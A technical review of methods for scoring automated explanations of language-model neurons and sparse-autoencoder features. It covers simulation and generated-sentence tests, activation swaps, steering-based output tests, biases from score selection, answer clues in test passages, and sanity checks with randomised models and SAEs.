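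These studies show that machine-made text shifts some features strongly. They don't show how much it shifts a typical feature, because a classifier can succeed even if only a few features differ. A writer's habits are also much easier to detect in a whole review than in a ten-word test sentence.

### Natural text can mislead too

Natural text has its own patterns, which differ from one collection to another. One BERT neuron, for example, seemed to respond to questions about songs on Quora and to dated events on Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of their four collections a sentence came from, using only BERT's internal representation of it. The sentences that most activate a neuron therefore come from a different region of the model's internal space in each collection.

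They also checked whether patterns found in one collection hold in the others. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs changed steadily in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none. A few patterns are therefore general, but most depend on the collection.

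This also affects the zero in the gardening example, which is the unit's average on one collection of natural text. The average on another collection could be higher or lower. A researcher who replaces generated controls with web pages still has to ask whether the unit is responding to the subject or to the way web pages are written.

### Ways to reduce the problem

Generating the positives and negatives the same way removes the 1.2 from the comparison, as long as machine-made text shifts both equally. For the negatives, a researcher can use sentences written from other units' explanations instead of asking for sentences that avoid the concept. SemanticLens does something similar for images by comparing each label's images with generated images of other labels. If being machine-made adds the same amount to every label's average, that amount cancels out of each label's normalized score.

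This approach shows only whether the concept matters within generated text. Instructing the model to write more naturally is unlikely to close the gap between generated and natural text by itself. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemini rewrote machine-written texts to sound more human, and the SAE-based detectors classified at most 8.7 percent of the rewritten texts as human. The instructions limited how much Gemini could change, so writing a text from scratch in a different style may work better. Kuznetsov and colleagues found generated student essays and customer reviews the hardest to detect, because models imitate human writing more closely in those genres.

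Editing natural sentences keeps most of the human wording, and changing only the concept makes the two versions easy to compare. The edit itself may still change more than intended. The same detector study asked Gemini to remove one feature at a time from a text, and measured each change as a share of that feature's typical activation. For well-explained features of the original model, the results were:

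| Texts | Change in the target feature | Average change in other active features |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Mixed subjects | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The edits were more precise on peer reviews than on the mixed collection, where many common features tracked punctuation or sentence boundaries. A rewrite can rarely remove these without changing the meaning. Even an average change of 0.07 can add up when a text has many active features. A control edit of about the same size that leaves the concept in place would show how much the editing alone affects the unit.

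Existing text can fill the empty cell in the gardening table. If natural sentences about gardening average 0.4, the concept adds the same amount to the activation in natural and generated text. An average of 0 would mean that gardening matters only in generated sentences, so the explanation would be misleading about ordinary text. An average of 1.6 would mean that gardening has a large effect in ordinary text, but comparing generated sentences with generated controls would miss most of it because the controls' style already activates the unit.

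The natural sentences must be new to the explainer, and where a researcher cuts them matters. Chen cut passages at random positions so that the activating token did not always appear in the same place. The simulator scored near zero with shuffled explanations, so it is unlikely that it was relying only on cues in the passages.

FADE measures clarity on generated positives and responsiveness on natural sentences. High clarity with low responsiveness would suggest that a unit responds to the generated text for some reason other than the described concept. For Puri and colleagues' own descriptions, average responsiveness was higher than average clarity, at 0.74 versus 0.67 for Gemma-2-2B's neurons and 0.78 versus 0.57 for its SAE features. Generated text therefore doesn't seem to inflate clarity much overall. But FADE's rated sentences include an unusually large share of strong activations,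 which may raise responsiveness, and averages can hide individual units with high clarity and low responsiveness.

Rare concepts remain the main obstacle to testing on natural text. A search can find more sentences about them, but it may favour sentences that use the explanation's words. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections of text, and that advice also applies to generated inputs. An explanation that holds in novels, web pages and generated sentences is less likely to depend on features peculiar to one kind of text.

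## Testing whether explanations predict the model's output

Simulation, detection and generated sentences all measure a unit's activation, not its effect on the model's output. Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero would remove that effect, but the neuron would still activate on the same inputs. Its explanation would therefore keep the same precision, recall and simulation score.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between a concept that a model encodes and one that it uses. Real networks can encode a concept but make little use of it. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that switching off highly selective units in image classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet101 reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. For groups of units, selectivity combined with average activity predicted the losses better than selectivity alone. A unit can therefore pass a test with generated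 images and still contribute little to the classifier's answer.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

To find out whether a model uses a unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and watch the output. Huang and colleagues do this by copying an activation from one input to another. For a neuron in GPT-2 XL with the explanation "years", the test works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
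2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and let the rest of the computation continue.
3. Read the model's answer.

If the neuron supplies the year in the answer, the model should now output 2001. If the model still outputs 2024, it is getting the year from somewhere else. Both sentences contain a year, so a test that only measured activations could give the neuron a perfect score whether or not the output changed.

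The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of sentence pairs in which the swap produces the expected answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the output matches the first sentence's answer}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The researchers used 256 pairs per task, so 64 successful swaps would give an IIA of 25 percent. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL already solved perfectly, so that mistakes by the model would not explain a failure. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital and choosing the right pronoun for a person's name.

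They also swapped many neurons at once. For each task, they ranked neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1 percent, the top 6 percent and so on up to all of them. One ranking used OpenAI's explanations and their scores, and another was random. The third used correlation, ranking neurons higher if they had high activations on the relevant tokens (such as the years) and low activations on the other tokens in the test sentences.

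Neurons chosen by correlation had by far the largest effect. In the first layer, swapping the top fifth by correlation produced 80 percent of the effect of swapping all neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about the same effect as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they had a larger effect than random neurons but a far smaller one than those chosen by correlation. Swapping a single neuron was not enough to change the answer on any task.

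The comparison is somewhat biased against the explanations because the correlation ranking used the test sentences themselves, while OpenAI's explanations came from other text. There were also too few relevant explanations to fill the larger selections. Only 4 percent of the explanations concern locations, so most neurons in a selection of 25 percent must usually have other explanations, and the selection unsurprisingly behaves like a random one. Numbers, the exception, had the most explanations, at 13 percent. But anyone choosing neurons to edit would face the same shortage, and Huang and colleagues conclude that choosing them by explanation would work about as well as choosing at random.

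The failure of single neurons is weaker evidence against their explanations, because when a researcher swaps one neuron, thousands of others keep their activations for 2023. A neuron could also have the same activation, say 8, on every year. "Years" would then be a perfect explanation, and the model might use the neuron to recognise that a year should come next, but the swap would replace 8 with 8 and change nothing. Both sentences in a pair contain an example of the concept, so this is a test for neurons that encode *which* year it is.

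The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes an experiment that ranked neurons without using explanations. The ranking was based on how much each neuron's activation differed between two prompts and how sensitive the output was to that neuron. Steering the top 100 of about 240,000 neurons flipped the model's prediction, while steering random neurons had almost no effect.

### Putting the predicted activations back

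Ablation scoring, which Bills and colleagues included in their 2023 work, replaces a neuron's activations with the ones the simulator predicted from the explanation. If the predictions are good, the model's output should hardly change. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\; m(x)\big)}{\text{average JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu),\; m(x)\big)}$$

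Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on a text $x$. The researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predictions $s(x)$ in the numerator and with the neuron's average activation $\mu$ in the denominator. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical.

Suppose that using the average activation changes the output by 0.010 and using the predictions changes it by 0.004. The score is $1 - 0.004/0.010 = 0.6$. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a score of 0 means they are no better than the average activation.

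Ablation scoring gives more weight to prediction errors that affect the output. The score doesn't measure how much the neuron affects the output, because the formula divides by the neuron's own effect. A neuron with a hundredth of the effect (changes of 0.00010 and 0.00004) would also score 0.6. The explanation doesn't have to mention the output either, since the simulator uses the explanation only to predict activations.

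The OpenAI team considered the effect of predicted activations on the model's output a better test than correlation, but they mostly used correlation because it took much less compute and they found it a reasonable substitute. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* ran a model on predicted activations for many features at once. The model did about as badly as it did with the output of the component containing those features set to zero.

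### Amplifying a feature and reading the text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether an explanation describes what a feature makes the model write. They hold the feature's activation at a fixed value on every token while the model continues three short prompts, including "I think" and "We". They do this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 short texts. They then produce two more sets of 12 by amplifying two randomly chosen features. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the explanation and all three sets and picks the set that fits the explanation best. The explanation passes if the judge picks the set produced with the explained feature, so random guessing would pass 33.3 percent of the time.

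The right strength varies from feature to feature, so the researchers adjusted it until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. KL divergence is another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

One feature had the explanation "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". Amplifying it produced text about a contagious epidemic, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn. The negative strengths produced text about other subjects, such as films and software. Half of the texts in a set may therefore give the judge little evidence.

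Besides VocabProj, which also starts from output tokens, the researchers introduced TokenChange, which amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. The table shows the pass rates for SAE features:

| Features | Strongest inputs | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three explanations joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (MLP layers) | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% | 55.5% |
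| GPT-2 small (between layers) | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-2 small (MLP layers) | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% | 37.2% |

These pass rates include correct guesses. If the judge recognised the right set for some features and guessed for the rest, a pass rate of 49.6 percent means it recognised the right set for only about 24 percent of features. For GPT-2's MLP layers, explanations based on the strongest inputs did no better than guessing.

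Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based explanations capture a feature's effect better than input-based ones, but the advantage depends on the model. Most of the gaps in the table could be chance, because each rate has a margin of error of two to three points. VocabProj, an output-based method, also comes last in two of the three rows. The advantage is clearer for features between the layers of Gemma-2 2B, where VocabProj's explanations passed 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for explanations based on the strongest inputs.

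TokenChange has an advantage in this test because it bases its explanations on the words that become more likely when researchers amplify a feature, and the test checks whether those words appear when the researchers amplify the feature again. This is a fair way to write explanations for someone who wants to steer the model, but the score is weak evidence of whether the explanations would be useful for anything else.

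The researchers call the test fairly noisy. The judge did better than three graduate students who matched explanations to texts for 100 features, so it is probably not the main source of the noise. Short continuations of three prompts are a small sample of what a feature can do.

### What the output adds to an explanation

The researchers manually compared the input-based and VocabProj explanations of 100 Gemma features. The two explanations were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they described different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for another 23 percent, the VocabProj explanation was a more general version of the input-based one. The remaining 13 percent had no clear relation. The comparison covered only explanations that passed both the input and output tests, so agreement is probably rarer among features in general.

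One feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Together, the two explanations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Output-based explanations can also cover features for which nobody has found an activating input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as inactive and built test inputs from each feature's VocabProj and TokenChange results. They activated 62 percent of the features between layers and 9 percent of those in MLP layers. Most successes came from an input containing only the start-of-text marker and one ordinary token. Such inputs show that a feature can activate, but not that it does so in ordinary writing.

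### Faithfulness in FADE

FADE's fourth score, faithfulness, asks how often the described concept appears when a researcher changes the unit's activation. Puri and colleagues have the subject model continue 50 natural sentences for 30 tokens each, at seven settings from −50 to 50. A second model then judges whether each continuation contains the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that contain it with the unit set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

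$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 1 of 50 continuations with the unit at zero and in 11 of 50 at the best setting, faithfulness is $(0.22 - 0.02)/(1 - 0.02) \approx 0.20$. A score of 1 means that some setting made the concept appear in every continuation.

The researchers' own descriptions had an average faithfulness of about 0.01 for neurons in Gemma-2-2b and 0.17 for SAE features. The neuron score is practically zero, because the formula takes the best setting, where one accidental mention of the concept in 50 continuations is enough for a score of 0.02.

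Part of the gap between neurons and SAE features may come from how the researchers intervene on them. For a neuron, they multiply its current activation, so an activation near zero stays small. For an SAE feature, they multiply the highest activation found in the dataset, which is a much stronger intervention on most tokens.

Describing a feature by its ten most promoted output words raised faithfulness to 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the researchers' own descriptions. But clarity, the test with generated sentences, fell from 0.57 to 0.38. This agrees with the results for VocabProj on Gemma. Faithfulness also misses units that suppress a concept, because a concept that is already rare in the output can hardly appear less often.

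### The output score in SAEExplainer

He and colleagues used the three-set test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues to evaluate SAEExplainer, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. SAEExplainer had the highest output score in five of the six combinations of model and layer. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, its explanations passed the test 76.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 70.0 percent for GPT-5's. The difference between SAEExplainer and GPT-5 was just short of statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level ($p = 0.058$).

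The training rewarded explanations only for producing text that activates the feature, so it would not necessarily improve output scores. The improvement may come from giving SAEExplainer the feature's direction as input, because the direction contains information about the feature's effect that a list of activating sentences lacks.

Rewarding activation more strongly seems to lower the output score. He and colleagues built their training data by generating several candidate explanations per feature and preferring those whose texts activated the feature most. When they increased the number of candidates from two to ten, the explanations became better at producing activating sentences, but their output scores fell. They suggest that selecting for high activation favours narrow explanations built around specific trigger words.

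Explanations can also do well on the input test but poorly on the output test in later layers. Near the end of Gemma-2-9B, SAEExplainer's explanations still passed the input test more than 80 percent of the time, but their output score was the lowest of the five depths tested.

### Whether an explanation of inputs should predict outputs

The original explanations were arguably never meant to predict outputs. OpenAI's explainer received only text and activations, and "this neuron activates on years" is a statement about inputs. If it holds on every input, a failed output test doesn't make it false. The explanation "competition in business" might fail the three-set test because the amplified text is about war, and "war" might fail a test with generated sentences, even though the first correctly describes the feature's inputs and the second correctly describes its outputs.

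This seems right about whether the explanation is true. It matters less for ablation scoring, where the explanation only has to predict activations. It also doesn't help someone who wants to act on the explanation. They need to know what activates a "deception" feature if they use it as an alarm, and what the feature does if they switch it off to make a model more honest.

Input-based scores are poor predictors of a feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues developed a score based on interventions and found that they could use it to explain features that input-based scores missed. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, several input-based scores correlated negatively with the intervention-based score. A feature with no recognisable pattern in its inputs may still have a clear effect on the output.

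### When amplification goes too far

Output tests have a similar problem to generated inputs, because strongly amplifying a unit can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. An SAE feature is normally inactive on most tokens, but the three-set test holds it at one value on all of them. FADE's most extreme settings for SAE features are 50 times the highest activation in its dataset. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that large changes can reverse a neuron's effect, in which case the test would misidentify the neuron's normal role.

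Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried doubling their KL targets on 800 features. The pass rates were similar, but the text often became incoherent. With a feature about buying things, the model wrote "purchase" over and over. The judge can still match such text to the explanation, because it is told to look for the explanation's words and ideas and disregard the quality of the writing. Puri and colleagues likewise acknowledge that FADE doesn't check whether its altered continuations make sense.

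Swapping activations between real sentences avoids extreme values, but the combination is still artificial because one neuron is set for the year 2000 and the rest for 2023. Researchers could also amplify a feature only within the range of its activations in natural text, and only on tokens where it is already active. The effects would be smaller and take more samples to detect, but they would be better evidence of what the feature does without intervention.

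## High scores without a good explanation

An explanation can score well on any of these tests for reasons unrelated to its quality. Researchers may have selected or trained it to suit the scoring formula, or the test items may contain clues to the correct answers. Some scores are nearly as high when the subject model has learned nothing, so they can't show that an explanation describes something the model learned.

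### Selecting an explanation by its score

SASC tests five candidate explanations on generated sentences and returns the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues report that score as the measure of the explanation's reliability. It is too high on average, because picking the highest score favors candidates whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose all five candidates are equally good, with a true score of 2, and the choice of sentences adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 2.6. With 25 candidates, the number Transluce generated for each neuron, it will average about 3.0. If the winner is tested again on new sentences, its new score will average 2.

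New sentences don't help if the formula gives the wrong explanation a higher score. A hypothetical unit responds to all days of the week, with an activation of 10 on "Wednesday", 6 on each other day, and 0 on everything else. A generator writes seven sentences for the explanation "Wednesday", all mentioning Wednesday, and seven for the correct explanation, "days of the week", each mentioning a different day. The table is based on the assumptions that the unit's standard deviation is 2, that the control sentences mention no days, and that days are rare and equally common in natural text.

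| Measure | "Wednesday" | "days of the week" |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation on generated sentences | 10 | 6.6 |
| SASC score | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| AUC (as in CoSy) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall on natural text | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Correlation on natural text | 0.56 | 0.98 |

SASC would choose "Wednesday", and its score would stay the same with a hundred more sentences about Wednesday. The AUC can't distinguish the two explanations, so a method that selects by AUC would have to choose between them arbitrarily. The correct explanation scores higher only on the measures that use natural text, because that text includes the other six days.

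INVERT selects its labels by AUC, and CoSy grades them by AUC. CoSy uses new images, so a label can't benefit from luck in the original photographs, but narrow labels can still score well under the same formula. INVERT had the highest AUC on most models in CoSy's benchmark but scored below CLIP-Dissect when Oikarinen and colleagues used human ratings and a correlation. The two studies used different neurons, but we would expect this reversal if part of INVERT's lead came from the shared formula.

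### Training an explainer on the score

He and colleagues go a step further and train the explainer itself on activations. For each feature, SAEExplainer writes several candidate explanations, and another language model writes a set of texts $T_e$ from each candidate $e$. If $a_t$ is the feature's highest activation on text $t$, the candidate's score is

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t$$

Training makes the explainer more likely to write the highest-scoring candidate and less likely to write one that scored clearly lower. The researchers then repeat the process with the improved explainer.

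Because the score is a maximum, one successful text is enough for a high score. Suppose the generator writes five sentences from the correct explanation, "days of the week", choosing a day at random each time. At least one sentence mentions Wednesday with probability $1-(6/7)^5$, or 54 percent, in which case the correct explanation ties with "Wednesday". Otherwise it scores lower, so it can never beat "Wednesday". Explanations that are too broad can also score well, because four failures out of five don't lower the score if the fifth sentence succeeds.

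One of SAEExplainer's explanations is about the programming language Dart and mentions its core library, a particular file, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". A sentence that included nearly all of these details activated the feature at 135.54, far above the listed maximum of 80.59. Neuronpedia's explanation, about code and web development, led to a sentence with an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's explanation is clearly more useful for activating the feature. But we can't tell from the sentence which details matter, or whether ordinary Dart code would activate the feature too.

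He et al. tested SAEExplainer only on features not used in training, so it can't have memorised the answers. Its explanations had the highest pass rate on generated sentences in five of the six combinations of model and layer. In the sixth, they passed 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for both Claude's and GPT-5's. These tests don't rule out a preference for narrow explanations, because the sentences were again written from the explanation. SAEExplainer's lead with human annotators and on the output test is better evidence that its explanations are good, because the training didn't reward either.

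Other held-out tests suggest that much of a gain can be specific to the score that produced it. SAGE's revised explanations, for example, improved on both new generated sentences and the simulation score for held-out text, but much more on the generated sentences. Selection also helped SASC on units with known answers. But it is a mistake to report the gain on the optimised score as if it measured how much the explanation improved.

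### Clues in the marked tokens

Even without any selection, a score can be high because the test items reveal the answers. Chen measured this in December 2026 with explanation-free rules, which may use the position of each token, the marks on the tokens and the division into passages, but not the explanation or the words themselves.

In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, the number of marked tokens is a clue to whether a passage activates the feature. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum. In an inactive passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens chosen pseudo-randomly. That number is the average count of tokens with activations above zero in the activating passages, rounded up.

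Suppose the activations on "See you Wednesday evening then" are 0, 0, 10, 2 and 1. Three tokens are active, but only "Wednesday" reaches 30 percent of the maximum. If the other activating passages follow the same pattern, each will have one mark, while each inactive passage will have three. Answering "yes" to passages with one mark and "no" to those with three would then get every item right.

Chen tried this on 1,001 stored test runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In these runs, activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and inactive passages had 3.6. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three rules and of the language models that originally scored these tests. It also includes results for 500 more features.

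| Method | First 500 features | Held-out 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| "Yes" unless the passage has the inactive passages' number of marks | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| "Yes" if the passage has fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| "Yes" if all the marked tokens are adjacent | 0.924 | 0.913 |

The best rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks on the inactive passages. The other two rules work without this number. Chen found them by looking at the first 500 features but fixed them before testing the held-out features, so their success there isn't a result of searching for a rule that fits.

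The evidence is weaker for other models. In 27 runs on Gemma-2-2B, the rule with the supplied number scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The rule based on the run's maximum scored 0.837, but its lead over the language models could easily be due to chance, and the adjacency rule scored 0.730. Neuronpedia also doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the public scoring code. The reconstruction is credible because the code reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs checked. However, nobody outside Neuronpedia can tell which version of the code Neuronpedia used.

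The passages in EleutherAI's current software contain a different clue. In Chen's reconstruction of these 32-token passages, the 25th token is marked in every inactive passage but in only 4.3 percent of activating ones. Labeling a passage as activating whenever that token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

### Clues in the position and order of passages

Simulation tests don't mark the active tokens, but the way researchers cut the passages can reveal where the activation is. For this GPT-2 SAE, Neuronpedia stores 17-token passages cut around the feature's strongest activation, and 91 percent of the activating passages peak on the ninth token. Predicting activity only on that token gives an average correlation of 0.73. Jev, using the real explanations, averaged only 0.48 on the stored passages of 49 features.

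OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list the five excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every token in the rest. These predictions scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and did better on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not receive the files' order, so it could not have used it. A predictor can therefore reach GPT-4's score without identifying which tokens within an excerpt activate the neuron.

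A small example shows how. Take two excerpts of four tokens, with true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 in one and 0, 0, 0, 0 in the other. Predicting 1 throughout the first excerpt and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.38, although the predictions don't distinguish the active token from its neighbours. Chen separates this kind of success from success within an excerpt:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

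Here $B$ is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between true and predicted excerpt averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between true and predicted token activations after subtracting each excerpt's average. In the example, the first term is zero and $r_{\text{between}}$ and $\hat B$ are both 1, so the score is $\sqrt{B}$, or 0.38.

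A predictor that gives every token in an excerpt the same value can score at most $\sqrt{B}$, which averaged 0.288 for the 400 neurons. GPT-4 and Jev both scored below that. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on these neurons. Differences between excerpts accounted for 0.027 of that lead and differences within excerpts for 0.010, so Jev was better mainly at recognising the relevant excerpts. An explanation deserves some credit for that, since it should include the topic of the strongest excerpts. But a single correlation can't show how much of the score comes from the topic and how much from finding the right tokens.

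### Whether scorers use the clues

To test whether the clue affected a language model's answers, Chen gave each inactive passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length and ran the fuzzing test again. The score of the rule based on the supplied number of marks fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, scored 0.861 in a new run with the old marks, and the new marks changed its score by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been relying on the clue.

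The answer may differ for other scorers. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their central token was unmarked, while Llama's acceptance rate fell by 4 points, which could be chance. The unmarked passages might be harder, but then Llama's small drop would be odd. Chen could not rerun Gemini with the new marks because Google has retired the model. Gemma 3 27B, which replaced it in the experiment, scored 0.028 higher without the clue, but a quarter of its responses were in an unusable format.

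When comparing SAEs, their ranking matters more than the size of their scores. In a published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for the one with 16,000. The count rule did 0.028 worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed the clue would have narrowed the published difference, not created it. With Llama as the scorer, removing the clue changed the gap between the two SAEs by only 0.004. But Llama didn't reproduce the published ranking with either set of marks, so this doesn't confirm that the ranking is right.

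Chen also compared Jev's ranking of 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages with its ranking on passages without the position clue. The rank correlation was 0.73, and a test with criteria fixed in advance did not show that the clue had reordered the features. Chen then planted a clue by duplicating the central token. Scores rose, but the order barely changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the test would detect a real reordering. The results are therefore only weak evidence that published rankings are right.

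Training a scorer on such items is riskier than prompting one. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages of 360 features to predict which tokens were active. On 100 other features, the model scored 0.526 with explanations, and a copy trained without explanations still scored 0.438. The model with explanations dropped to 0.193 on natural text without the position clue. Training a simulator therefore requires both training and test passages without these clues.

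### Clean passages and shuffled explanations

In the 64-token passages that Chen cut from web text, a token's position gives no clue to whether the feature is active there, and predicting activity at the centre scored only 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score did not come only from general guesses, such as that nouns tend to be active. The real explanation did better than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features.

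Differences within passages contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens and not just the right passages. Chen also compared Jev with two predictors that used the true activations. The first was given the average activation of every passage and scored 0.166. The second was given the best single position to guess for each feature and scored 0.171. Jev beat both, but its lead over the first was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Llama-3.1-8B, whose score also depended on having the right explanation, beat the best-position predictor on only 25 of the 49 features.

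Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the clean ones, and the missing position clue seems the obvious reason. It turned out not to be. Chen cut the same activations from web text in four ways, for 43 of the features, and ran Jev on each version:

| Position of the activation | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shortening the passages from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084 on average, while centring the activation lowered it by 0.006. Shorter passages probably score higher because they have fewer inactive tokens on which a simulator can wrongly predict activity. Simulation scores are therefore hard to compare if the passages differ in length, even when neither set contains a position clue.

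### Untrained models

A score can depend on the explanation and still reveal little about what the subject model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What is random |
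|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except the vectors that represent tokens |
| Fully randomised | All weights |
| Before training | All weights, at their original starting values |
| Noise control | The input, with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token |

The researchers drew the new weights for the two randomised versions with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the explanations and judged them in a fuzzing test, which the researchers scored by AUC.

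In many settings, especially in the larger models, the trained and random versions had similar scores, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that explanation scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer models.

The noise control helps explain the result. In an untrained model, the word "papers" still enters as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. One such feature activated on passages about sandpaper, students' papers and vehicle documents because they all contained the word "papers", and its explanation correctly named the word. In the noise control, "papers" has a different vector each time, so a feature has nothing consistent to detect.

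A high score for the "papers" explanation is therefore correct. But a high average score doesn't show that the SAE has found concepts the model learned in training. Not every explanation of an untrained model was good. One feature's strongest activations were all on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but Llama's explanation was about "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

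Heap and colleagues found a difference that the average scores had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation. The entropy is zero for a feature that activates only on "papers" and rises as more tokens share the activation. In trained models, it increased in later layers. In random models, it stayed low. Only trained models had features with both high entropy and high explanation scores. One of these activated on surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and its explanation scored 0.90.

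Entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, since a feature that activates on unrelated tokens also has high entropy. But it does show that training changes the features in a way that isn't visible in the average fuzzing score. The average scores also didn't reflect the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, an SAE with far fewer features, only four of them active at a time, reconstructed the model's state much less accurately but had similar explanation scores.

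Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They point out that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE may describe faithfully. In their experiments with artificial data, random layers preserved the sparse structure of the input and sometimes seemed to increase it. They leave open which of these effects explains the results for language models.

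### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, whose weights determine when each feature is active, and a decoder, whose directions determine what each feature adds to the rebuilt state. They compared a fully trained SAE with three restricted versions:

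- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to distinguish 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random passages that did not. For one common SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the explanations had an average score of 0.90 with the fully trained SAE and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7.

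The researchers also ran tests that need no explanations. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the model's state. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best indicates a property, such as whether a review is positive, and measures how accurately that feature classifies texts. Causal editing changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. The table gives averages over three training runs of the same SAE design.

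| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sparse probing results may partly reflect selection. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any property by chance, just as the best of many candidate explanations will score well partly by luck. Even the frozen encoder scores well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

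Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE did better than the restricted SAEs by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say that the restricted SAEs match the trained one. The explanation scores come from a single training run, so they have no significance test.

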